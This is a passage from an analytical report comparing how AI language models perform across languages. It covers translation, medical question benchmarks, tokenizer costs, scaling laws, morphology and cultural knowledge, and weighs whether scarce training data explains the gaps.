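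This is good evidence that cancelling errors do not decide which model scores highest. It does not show that any particular score is accurate, since cancellation could raise every model's score. But because cancelling errors make scores too high, they cannot explain why most models' scores fell so sharply on the African and South American routes. A model could lose points by translating well into Guarani and then garbling the translation back, but misreading good Guarani is also a failure in Guarani.

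Skorobogat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between their round-trip scores and ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The comparison covered six model configurations and seven languages, including French, Japanese and Russian. The result supports the method for languages with plenty of data but doesn't show how accurate it is for Quechua or Hausa.

### Medical questions in nine languages

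*HealMed* comes closer to showing whether a person would get a correct answer to a question, which translation scores do not show. It contains 1,000 items from nine English medical datasets, translated into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The items include multiple-choice questions, questions about whether one statement follows from or contradicts another, and questions that require free-text answers. A team of 23 physicians and other medical experts spent two years on the project, and two experts fluent in both languages reviewed every translation.

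The researchers tested fourteen models on the first two parts: five closed models, six general open-weight configurations and three open-weight models specialised in medicine. For each model, they subtracted its average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu from its average in the other six languages. The gaps were 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points for the closed models and 13.6 to 20.8 points for the medical models, so training in medicine did not make up for weakness in a language. Among the general open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B had the largest gap, 26.8 points. Gemma-3-27B had almost the same overall accuracy, about 65 percent, but a gap of only 9.7 points.

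Thai does not really belong with the other two low-resource languages. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy in Thai was 5.9 points below English, slightly better than in Chinese. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. One of the multiple-choice sets, with 75 questions per language, shows how differently individual models behaved (percentage correct):

| Model | Access | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
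|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 91 | 92 | 89 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 93 | 93 | 92 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 93 | 87 | 92 | 87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 73 | 71 | 65 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 84 | 77 | 67 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open | 85 | 80 | 51 | 20 |

The comparison favors closed models because they are newer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 date from 2026, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 came out in 2024. The 26.8-point figure comes from an old model and should not be taken to represent open-weight models today. But age does not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's o4-mini and Qwen3-32B are both from 2025, and on the same 75 Zulu questions o4-mini got 83 percent right, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning got 37 percent. The 2026 open-weight models that Burkert and colleagues tested also trailed the best closed ones in low-resource languages.

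Some of the lost accuracy may be unrelated to medicine. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B answered one of the 75 Zulu questions correctly. Picking letters at random would have done far better, so the model probably often failed to return a usable letter. That fault would be as unhelpful to a patient as a lack of medical knowledge, but a developer could fix it more easily.

On the free-text questions, the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, did as well in the three lower-resource languages as in the other six. All eight open-weight models did worse in the lower-resource languages. Across the ten models, 10 percent of English answers scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 47 percent in Swahili and 60 percent in Zulu. Language problems were the most common fault. In Zulu, 64 percent of answers had problems with medical terms, and 31 percent were in the wrong language or mixed two languages.

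A language model did this scoring, and the researchers checked its scores against those of medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, not in Swahili or Zulu. The two agreed closely in Thai, but in Japanese only 64 percent of the model's scores came within a point of the experts'. The model also rated Gemini 3 Flash higher in Zulu than in English on all three sets of questions, which is possible but a reason for caution. The multiple-choice results are more reliable because marking a letter right or wrong requires no judgment.

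### What expert review changed

Most multilingual benchmarks use machine translation with little checking by experts. *HealMed* kept the original machine translation of each question as well as the revised version, so it could compare how models performed on the two.

Switching from the machine translations to the reviewed versions changed accuracy on the multiple-choice and statement-pair items by an average of 5.8 percentage points in Zulu, 3.8 in Swahili and 4.9 in Thai, sometimes up and sometimes down. Experts had rated the accuracy of the machine translations at 4.7 out of 5 on average, and reviewers changed only 1.1 percent of the words in Zulu and 1.8 percent in Swahili. On English questions, which were identical in both versions, the average change was 0.2 points.

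The shifts may occur because a few badly translated words can spoil a question, or because scores in these languages are unstable. Either way, they are about as large as the closed models' gaps. A 2-point gap between English and Zulu could therefore reflect the model, the translation or chance, but a 27-point gap is too large for the translation to explain.

On free-text questions, models scored lower on the reviewed version in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The researchers suspect that the judging model is biased toward the literal wording of machine translation. If so, tests that rely on machine translation make models look better than they would to someone who asks a question in natural Thai or Swahili.

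### Reading a passage in another language

A multilingual test usually changes the question, the answer and the language in which the model must write, all at once. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) changed only the language of the passage the model read. They gave five models from five laboratories a passage from an article in one of 18 languages, using professional human translations of the same article. The question was the same every time, and the model always answered in English, so any difference should come from how well the model understood the passage.

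They scored answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. The score combines them:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

On the more demanding questions, the models' average score was 0.456 when the passage was in English and 0.078 lower when the passage was in one of the 16 target languages, a loss of about 17 percent. All five models had this gap, and it persisted for articles published after their training data ended, so they are unlikely to have simply memorised the English versions.

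The researchers treated Portuguese separately, as an example of a language with plenty of data, and it still scored 0.061 below English. Languages with less data scored on average only another 0.016 lower, so the gap between English and Portuguese makes up nearly four fifths of their average gap with English. Swahili even had a smaller gap than Portuguese.

The scoring method may account for some of this gap. A model that reads an English passage can copy its wording, which will probably overlap with the English reference answer. A model that reads Portuguese has to translate, and it may write "physician" where the reference has "doctor", which lowers the score even though the answer is correct. da Silva and Eicher acknowledge that measures based on shared words penalise good paraphrases, and they asked people to compare pairs of answers without knowing the language of the passage. When the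 raters had a preference, they chose the answer from the language with more data 62 percent of the time. That is evidence of a real difference, although the raters often disagreed when they scored single answers.

The gap was also largest when a model had to find or rearrange facts stated in the passage, and smaller when it had to draw broader conclusions, so it did not grow with the difficulty of the question. A model may therefore perform worse in some languages even on easy tasks, such as extracting a date from a letter, that developers might assume are safe in any language.

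### African languages and speech

All four of these studies include African languages, but only a handful, and the results do not support a single figure for the continent. Burkert and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 with high reasoning scored 0.77 in Tigrinya and 0.67 in Kinyarwanda on round-trip translation. Open-weight models that could answer medical questions in Swahili often failed in Zulu. The earlier test of medical answers in Hausa showed the same split between a frontier model and small local models.

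Broader benchmarks exist, but their results are older. *AfroBench*, by Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2025), combines 22 datasets to cover 64 African languages and 15 tasks, from sorting news articles by topic to mathematics. It found large gaps between English and African languages on most tasks. The models it tested include GPT-4o, which newer systems outperform by a wide margin in some African languages. *AfroBench*'s breadth is still valuable because many of the 64 languages have no 2026 results.

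Written tests also miss people who would rather speak to a system than type. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) is an open-weight family of speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of which no such system had covered before. Its accuracy measure is the character error rate:

*character error rate = (wrong + missing + extra characters) ÷ characters in the correct transcript*

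Meta's largest model had a character error rate below 10 percent in 78 percent of the languages. That is a remarkable extension of coverage, but the threshold is generous. If 10 percent of characters were wrong at random, about four in ten five-letter words would contain a mistake. The error rate was higher than that in more than 300 languages. If a chatbot relies on such a transcript, any misheard words add to its own weaknesses in the language.

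### How far the gaps have narrowed

Burkert and colleagues plotted translation scores against models' release dates and found that the average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages. The best recent models score about 0.74 in low-resource languages. The trend compares different models, and few of them are from before 2025, so its starting point is uncertain.

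Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect. Languages that already score well have little room to improve, so others catch up even if progress is equally fast everywhere. One way to allow for this is to measure how much of the shortfall from a perfect score newer models removed. The shortfall fell from 0.18 to 0.15 in high-resource languages, a reduction of 17 percent, and from 0.67 to 0.49 in low-resource languages, a reduction of 27 percent. By this measure, low-resource languages improved about 1.6 times as much as high-resource ones, although their raw gain was six times as large (0.18 compared with 0.03).

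OpenAI's models, all tested without reasoning, show how uneven the progress has been:

| Model | German | Kinyarwanda | Tigrinya | Dzongkha | Fijian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

In 2024, one model was useless in Tigrinya and in Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. Its successors preserve most of the meaning in both languages, but performance in Kinyarwanda has barely changed.

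The best closed models now translate some smaller languages almost as well as larger ones. With high reasoning, GPT-5.5 scores 0.90 in Albanian and 0.88 in Maltese, compared with 0.91 in German. GPT-5.4's medical results are similarly even across the nine languages of *HealMed*. Large gaps remain in Fijian and Quechua for every model, and in many more languages for small or open-weight models, which are the ones people can run without a reliable internet connection.

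Several older findings can no longer safely be generalized to all AI systems. The clearest case is GPT-4o's results in Tigrinya and Dzongkha. Refusals are another, since GPT-4o declined to answer 2 percent of the free-text medical questions in Zulu and GPT-5.4 declined none. Research from 2024 and 2025 also found that AI systems had trouble translating idioms, dates and numbers. When Burkert and colleagues looked for hard test sentences, however, a frontier model handled nearly all such cases well in a trial that included Fijian and Kinyarwanda. Idioms were still among the hardest material for the mostly open-weight models that Skorobogat and colleagues tested across four languages, so the older finding about idioms still holds for some systems in use.

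## Whether scarce training data causes the gaps

The main evidence for premise 2 is the close match between a language's share of web text and its scores. In the translation tests by Burkert and colleagues, the correlation of 0.86 is with the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share, so each doubling of that share goes with the same gain in score. The crawl has about 60,000 times as many German pages as Fijian ones, or roughly 16 doublings, and German's average score is 0.59 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. That is an average gain of about 0.037 per doubling.

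Doubling the amount of Fijian text would add one more page in every million, compared with another 60,000 for German. A little added text should therefore raise a small language's score considerably. Still, Fijian would need 256 times as much text (eight doublings) to get halfway to German's score, and even then it would have fewer pages than Icelandic.

Related languages often have similar grammar and similar resources, so the 29 languages are not independent pieces of evidence. Burkert and colleagues checked whether relatedness produced the correlation. The correlation was 0.86 among the ten Indo-European languages, 0.84 among the other 19, and 0.89 when they averaged each language family into a single point.

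In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) covered far more languages. They turned a linguists' database of 2,660 languages into questions, such as whether adjectives come before nouns in a given language. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than the language's location, family or social position. But the questions test facts about a language, which a model could learn from a description in English. Accuracy was also low. GPT-4o, the best model tested, got 36.7 percent right and would have done at least as well by always giving the most common answer to each question.

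The strength of the link varies between models. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar et al., 2026) cites an earlier analysis of how closely models' answers match the values that surveys find in different societies. In that analysis, the amount of digital material in a language accounted for 72 percent of the variation in this match for GPT-4-turbo and 44 percent for the later GPT-4o.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

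Maltese and Kinyarwanda have about the same tiny share of the crawl, yet GPT-5.5 translates Maltese far better. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from being an official language of the European Union, which brings carefully translated documents and steady institutional support. The volume of web text is therefore not all that matters, and several other things vary along with it:

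- Tokenizers cut some languages into many more pieces than others.
- Scripts differ in how much computer storage each character takes and in how many other languages use them.
- Some grammars may make text harder to predict.
- Wealthy countries pay for digitisation, translation and research, besides producing more web pages.
- Developers put more post-training effort into some languages than others.
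- A test may be harder, or badly translated, in some languages.

Languages with little text tend to be at a disadvantage on several of these factors at once, so correlations across existing languages cannot separate their effects. Researchers can separate some of them by training their own models on data they control.

### Learning from fewer examples

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained 1,989 small models, each on a single language and without post-training, using 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text. The models covered 252 languages, only 28 of which had enough text for 1 billion tokens. In every language, prediction improved on average with more text, but the gains shrank as the amount of text grew.

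Researchers describe such curves with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's errors to its size and its training data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted one to 774 training experiments, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Its basic form is:

*loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β*

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the unpredictability that no model can remove. The other letters are constants the researchers estimate from the results. If β were 0.3, ten times as much text would halve the last term, and halving it again would take a hundred times the original amount.

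Longpre and colleagues plotted scaling curves for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili and found them nearly parallel, so extra text and parameters brought similar returns in all six languages. The returns for Hindi and Swahili then fell because the text ran out. In the dataset they used, both languages have less than 0.3 percent as much text as English, so a long training run repeats the same pages many times.

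Repeated text is worth less each time. With U tokens of unique text and D tokens of training in total, where D is larger than U, the formula counts the effective amount as:

*effective text = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) ÷ λ]*

The constant λ sets how quickly repeating text loses its value. If U is the amount of unique text, the effective amount cannot exceed U × (1 + 1/λ), however long training continues. If λ were 0.5, the limit would be three times the unique text. A developer with a large budget can therefore make up for only part of a shortage by training for longer.

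### Words cut into more pieces

Tokenizers built mainly on English also put other languages at a disadvantage before training starts, because they cut words in those languages into smaller pieces. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 averages 1.24 tokens per word in English and 1.60 to 1.71 in Portuguese, French and Spanish. A model therefore gets less content from a given number of Spanish tokens than from the same number of English tokens.

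Splitting words into fragments can also distort test results. Many multiple-choice tests score each answer by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer's tokens. Each extra token usually lowers the score, even if the model has learned the answer.

To find out how much of a gap this explains, the same study trained small models with a separate tokenizer for each language. On a set of easy science questions, this raised accuracy in Spanish from 53.3 to 55.8 percent and cut the gap with English by about a sixth, from 14.3 to 11.8 points. The effect could be larger in Khmer or Tigrinya, which tokenizers split into much smaller pieces than Spanish, but the experiment did not include them.

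*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives tokenization a bigger role. It concludes that many gaps shrink when researchers equalise how they split text into tokens, how they encode it and how much data from each language they train a model on. It presents this as evidence that design choices matter more than any difficulty in the languages themselves. But one of those choices is the amount of training data, so this conclusion is compatible with premise 2.

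### What the extra tokens cost

Even when answers are equally good, extra tokens make them more expensive. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, calls this a "token tax" in an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis. Burkert and colleagues measured it by counting how many characters each tokenizer fits into a token, then comparing each language with English. European languages close to English need about 1.1 times as many tokens per character as English. Khmer needs 2.2 times as many with Google's tokenizer, and the worst-affected languages need 10 to 13 times as many with Mistral's and NVIDIA's tokenizers.

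Suppose a charity's chatbot processes 10 million characters a month, a token holds five English characters, and the price is $3 per million tokens. These three numbers are illustrative, but the multipliers come from the measurements.

| Text | Multiplier | Tokens | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 2 million | $6.00 |
| Khmer, Google's tokenizer | 2.2 | 4.4 million | $13.20 |
| Khmer, at the highest multiplier | 13 | 26 million | $78.00 |

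The two Khmer rows are directly comparable because both tokenizers process the same text. At the same price per token, the charity would pay about six times as much with the less efficient tokenizer. It would also fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, about six times as fast.

The comparison with English is less certain. Burkert and colleagues warn that characters carry different amounts of information in different scripts, and a Chinese character conveys more than a Latin letter. Suppose a message takes 1,000 characters in English and 400 in Chinese. With a multiplier of 2.5, the low end of the range for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the two versions would cost the same. With 4.7, the high end, the Chinese version would cost 88 percent more. A fair price comparison would use the same document in each language.

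### Sharing a model with other languages

Most chatbots use one model for all languages, so the languages share its parameters. Chang and colleagues tested the effect of this sharing by training another 8,454 small models, each on a target language plus ten others. They kept the target language's tokenizer fixed, so tokenization could not explain the differences. They worked out how much text in the target language alone would have given the same result.

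For languages with 1 million tokens of their own, adding text from similar languages helped as much as having 33 percent more text in the language itself. Adding text from dissimilar languages helped as much as having 22 percent more. But for languages with 1 billion tokens, adding a billion tokens of other languages hurt as much as deleting 63 percent of the language's own text, or 88 percent in the smallest models.

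The gain comes from cross-lingual transfer. The loss probably comes from limited capacity, which would explain why it was worst in the smallest models. These models had at most 45 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models in use, so the 63 and 88 percent figures are weak evidence of how well a current chatbot performs in English.

Longpre and colleagues included much larger models in their experiments and found a milder penalty for adding languages. By their formula, a developer who wants to serve four times as many languages without losing quality in any of them needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs about a third less text of its own, because training on the others helps. The computing needed for training still rises 3.8-fold, almost in proportion to the number of languages, which makes coverage partly a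 commercial decision.

How well a model learns a language depends on which other languages it is trained on. Longpre and colleagues estimated the effect of training on two languages together for 1,444 pairings of 38 languages, with direct measurements for 80 pairs. On their scale, 0 means the second language makes no difference to learning the first, and a negative score means it interferes. The average was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, while Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language. English was among the five most helpful second languages for 19 of 30 languages.

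The two studies reached different conclusions about which languages best help a model learn another. Longpre and colleagues found that a shared script mattered most, followed by a shared language family. In the models that Chang and colleagues trained, similar sentence structure explained 24 percent of the variation in results, and adding shared vocabulary and geographic closeness raised this only to 26 percent. Either way, a language with no well-documented relatives is likely to benefit less from training on other languages.

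Both studies measured how well a model predicts text, so they did not test whether it can use facts learned in one language to answer questions in another. GPT-5.4 did as well on one set of medical questions in Zulu as in English, but it probably learned most of the facts in other languages and needed only enough Zulu to understand the questions. Such transfer may explain why the best closed models do much better on medical questions in Swahili and Zulu than the scarcity of text in those languages would suggest.

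### Whether some languages are harder to learn

Schlaepfer also argues that AI works badly in low-resource languages because of design choices and a lack of datasets, not because these languages suit AI less well than English does. Linguists and computer scientists still disagree about whether some languages are inherently less suited to AI.

The argument centres on agglutinative languages, which build long words from many parts. In Turkish, *arabaları* consists of *araba* (car), a plural ending and an ending that marks the object of a verb. Fusional languages such as Spanish tend to pack several meanings into one ending. Agglutinative languages have so many possible word forms that most are rare, and a model may see few examples of each.

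Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, confirmed that models do worse on agglutinative languages, even after allowing for the number of training tokens. They then tested three possible reasons:

1. Tokenizers might cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. In 22 languages, they found the opposite. Tokenizers made a cut at the boundary between stem and ending in 66 percent of agglutinative words and 53 percent of fusional ones.
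2. Tokenizers might be less efficient. Agglutinative texts were 3.5 percent longer in tokens, but this did not predict performance. A measure of how evenly a text uses the vocabulary explained only 3 percent of the variation, compared with 10 percent for the type of grammar.
3. Models might get less content than the size of the dataset suggests. In the usual encoding, a Latin letter takes one byte of storage and a Khmer character takes three, so a megabyte of Khmer holds far less text than a megabyte of English.

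To test the third reason, Arnett and Bergen used models whose developers had adjusted the training data for these differences in storage. They compared the models' perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). Perplexity averaged 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that the amount of data, rather than grammar, explains the gap.

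Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, reply that the experiments cannot support this. The adjusted models also had different tokenizers, larger vocabularies and other training data, any of which could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in all three tests. They propose training pairs of models with the same language, tokenizer and test set, differing only in whether the amount of data is adjusted.

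They also object to comparing perplexity between languages at all. A Spanish question about playing chess can be translated into English as "Do you know how to play chess?" or "Can you play chess?" Both are correct, but one may be easier for a model to predict, so the choice of translation can determine which language looks harder.

Poelman and colleagues offer another possible reason why agglutinative languages are harder to model. In the proceedings of the European Parliament, an average English token has about two different neighbours within words, while a Finnish one has about seven. More possible continuations make the next token harder to guess. They have not yet tested whether this measure predicts how well models perform.

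Their criticism is persuasive. An 8 percent difference that narrowly misses statistical significance is weak evidence of no difference. The parallel curves in *ATLAS* show that models improve at a similar rate in six languages, but some of those languages could still have been harder from the start. Grammar may well contribute to some gaps, but scarce data is the better-established cause, because Chang and colleagues varied the amount of text a thousandfold within single languages and saw large effects each time.

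### Before and after post-training

One can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by testing the same model before and after post-training. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) does this for six families of open-weight models in 101 languages. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and counts how often a model gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent.

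The table shows averages for the largest model in each family, with languages grouped by how much text each has in Common Crawl. The last column is the loss as a share of the accuracy above 50 percent.

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Before post-training | After | Loss in points | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
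| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

The languages with the most text were 32.5 points ahead of those with the least before post-training and 32.0 points ahead after it. At least for grammar, the gap therefore comes from pretraining. Post-training lowers accuracy everywhere but does not widen the gap.

The languages with the least text lost the fewest points in post-training, because the models had so little grammatical ability in them to lose. Chen and Jumelet's claim that low-resource languages lose the most is therefore true only relative to what the models could do in each language before post-training.

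The loss also depended heavily on the developer. In the languages with the most text, Gemma 4 lost 7.1 points in post-training and Qwen 3.5 lost 1.0. Some of this may come from the test, because Chen and Jumelet gave the models plain text before post-training and the same sentences in a chat format afterward. Deliberately rebalancing the training data did not make up for the lack of text in TinyAya, a small model designed for low-resource languages. It scored 62 percent in the languages with the least text and 98 percent in those with the most.

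Grammar is only a small part of what people want from a chatbot. Post-training also shapes whether an answer is complete, which a test of word endings cannot measure. Post-training may be why chatbots left details out of their Spanish answers to voters.

### Robots that understand only English

A robot experiment shows that later training can also leave a model less able to use languages it learned earlier. In *Beyond English*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that control a simulated robot arm based on images of a scene and a written instruction. Developers build these by training an existing image-and-text model further on robot movements, mostly with English instructions. The researchers translated the instructions into Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic, and also ran the models with no instruction. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell compared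 with English, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Robot model | Main languages of the underlying model | Chinese | French | Arabic | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | English | 28.6 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 27.5 |
| π0.5 | English | 39.6 | 38.0 | 41.4 | 43.5 |
| ABot-M0 | English, Chinese and others | 11.8 | 30.3 | 31.6 | 31.9 |

The first two robots did about as well with an instruction in another language as with no instruction at all. They still completed many tasks because the task was often clear from the scene. ABot-M0 builds on Qwen-VL, a model trained on a lot of Chinese, and it kept much of its ability to follow Chinese instructions. Eight other robots built on Qwen-VL also did better in Chinese than in French, Russian or Arabic.

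Robots whose underlying models learned from more Chinese did better in Chinese, which fits premise 2. But the comparison is not clean, because the underlying models differ in more than their languages. One English-centred robot, Cosmos Policy, also kept much of its performance in French, losing 17 points compared with 48 when it had no instruction.

The French results of the Qwen-based robots are harder to explain by scarcity. Chen and colleagues classify French as low-resource, but it makes up 4.6 percent of web pages, close to the 5.0 percent for Chinese. By their account, part of the gap arises because an instruction in another language produces different internal activity from the same instruction in English, and the robot learned to act only on the English pattern. They made the patterns more alike with further training in several languages, which reduced the gap without requiring more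 French web pages.

### When English is not the best language

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested three models in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, and none performed best in English. If training data alone determined performance, English would have come first for all three. The questions test whether a reader can keep track of a short text, for example: "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary. Did Mary deceive Lucy?" The researchers asked 40 native speakers of each of 12 languages such questions and ran each model 40 times per language.

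| Language | Humans | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Turkish | 96% | 78% | 85% | 88% |
| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

English ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok-3, it was one of five leading languages with no significant differences between them. GPT-4o did better in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has far fewer speakers and far less text. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, did better in Turkish than in Chinese. Japanese came last for all three models, with scores close to the 50 percent that guessing would give, even though there are more web pages in Japanese than in Spanish.

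Moskvina and colleagues found that accuracy fell as a language's vocabulary became less like that of Spanish. This finding is less informative because they chose Spanish for the comparison after seeing that it did well. They also adapted all the questions from an English test, and some may be trickier in Japanese, although Japanese speakers had no trouble with them. The models they tested are from 2024 and 2025, so the languages may rank differently on newer ones.

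The result still counts against any claim that more data always means better performance, but it counts less against the correlation with translation scores. Most of the 12 languages have a lot of text, and at 0.037 per doubling, Japanese's lead over Spanish in web pages would correspond to a difference of only about 0.01. The tokenizer, the type of task or the wording of a question can easily outweigh a difference that small.

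### Gaps that come from the measurement

Some gaps between languages, and some apparent equality, come from the unit in which researchers report a score. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that measures per byte or per character can mislead because scripts differ in how they encode the same content. Suppose an English model and a Khmer model are equally uncertain about the same sentence, which takes 100 bytes in English and 300 in Khmer. The Khmer model would seem three times as good per byte because its uncertainty is spread over three times as many bytes.

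Measured accuracy also depends on how models are tested. When Chen and Jumelet put a short sentence in the target language before each test item, accuracy rose by about 2 points. When they asked models directly which of two sentences was correct, the accuracy of the largest Llama model before post-training fell from 81 to 55 percent. A developer who only asked directly might wrongly conclude that the model lacked grammatical knowledge.

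Faults like these could explain gaps of a few points, but not the difference between German and Fijian in translation. Those scores compare English with English, so neither bytes nor badly translated questions could affect them.

### How much data explains

Every developer can draw on the same few pages of Fijian on the open web. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning scored almost the same in German translation and very differently in Fijian. Between German and Fijian, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by about 0.055 with each halving of web text, while GPT-5.5's fell by about 0.016. OpenAI may have collected more Fijian text than the web offers. Model size, reasoning time and the choice of training data probably matter as well.

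Scarce data is therefore the best explanation for why Fijian, Quechua and Guarani come last for nearly every model, but it does not by itself determine how far behind they are. Premise 2 holds in a modest form, in which a shortage of text puts a language at risk of a large gap and developers' choices determine much of the gap's size. National wealth affects a model's performance only through the text, translations and developer attention that money helps to provide.

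The remedy depends on the language. Where there is very little text, people need to write, record or digitise more of it, and even modest amounts should help. Developers can get more from that text by also training on related languages. Longpre and colleagues also found that adapting an existing multilingual model works better than starting from scratch unless the model is trained on more than 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Only seven of the languages that Chen and Jumelet tested have at least 100 billion tokens in Common Crawl.

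For Khmer and Tigrinya, a better tokenizer would cut costs immediately, regardless of the supply of text. For Spanish and French, the shortage is in the later stages of training, where developers could add example instructions and complete answers in those languages.

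## Cultural knowledge and values as separate from language

A model can learn a language from plenty of text that contains little about some of the places where people speak it. English is Nigeria's official language and has more web text than any other, yet a chatbot can answer someone in Lagos in faultless English and get the facts about Nigeria wrong. Cultural knowledge here means facts about a place, including its history, laws, food and everyday conventions. Cultural values are people's views of what is right or important, which can't be marked correct or incorrect as facts can.

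*NaijaFacts* (2026), a benchmark of facts about Nigeria, distinguishes a lack of knowledge about a place from weakness in a language. It put questions to models in Pidgin, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, and had them answer either in the same language or in English. If the models had the facts but struggled to express them in, say, Hausa, answering in English should have helped, but it changed accuracy by no more than 2 points for any model.

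The researchers also asked the models about Britain and the United States, in English and in the four Nigerian languages. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did almost equally well in both, so they could process the Nigerian languages but lacked facts about Nigeria. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 scored 28 to 32 points lower in the Nigerian languages, a loss of about two thirds of their English scores. A Hausa speaker who uses one of these weaker models faces both the language problem and the missing facts. Someone in Lagos who writes in English avoids the language problem but probably not the missing facts.

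A model can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests models on nearly 5,000 constructed conversations in which a user asks about a picture, such as what something costs or how warm it is. Most of the conversations contain clues to the user's country, such as the name of a local shop or the format of a phone number. Models could name the country about 80 percent of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but they chose the local currency or unit much less reliably. A user in Delhi might therefore get a price in dollars even though the model could have worked out that the user was in India. Telling the models to infer the user's background before answering mostly closed this gap for the larger ones, without additional training data.

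### Four kinds of knowledge

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, tested regional knowledge far more broadly, with over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. The questions come from school and university exams, professional certification, and licensing exams such as driving tests. About 78 percent had not appeared in public datasets, so models are less likely to have memorised them. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English, so each exists in two versions. It also sorted the questions into four types. The table gives GPT-5.5's own accuracy on each type, averaged across languages. Guessing would score 25 percent.

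| Type | What determines the answer | Example | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | It is the same everywhere | A law of physics | 78.7% | 76.0% |
| Region-conditional | It depends on a country's rules or institutions | The voting age | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Region-anchored | It is a fixed fact about a place that English sources also cover | A major war | 86.1% | 82.5% |
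| Region-embedded | It is a fixed fact about a place that mainly local sources cover | A traditional instrument | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| All questions | | | 77.5% | 71.3% |

The four frontier models in the study scored on average 14.5 points lower on questions about local knowledge (region-embedded) than on questions about widely documented facts (region-anchored). Open-weight models had almost the same drop, 14.4 points, but scored much lower on both kinds of question. A model that correctly answers questions about when a country's wars took place may therefore do much worse on questions about its music or cooking.

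Some of the drop may come from how the researchers sorted the questions. The question types are not matched for difficulty, and GPT-5.5 decided which facts English sources cover well. If it labelled facts as local because they seemed obscure, the labels may partly reflect gaps in its own knowledge. Two human annotators labelled a sample of 100 questions without seeing the model's labels, and on average they agreed with it on about 80 percent. The labels are therefore reasonable, but the exact size of the drop depends on them.

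### Models that do better in the original language

In most of the comparisons so far, models did best in English. Here GPT-5.5 and the other frontier models did better in the original languages than in English, GPT-5.5 by 6.2 points. Most open-weight models still did better in English.

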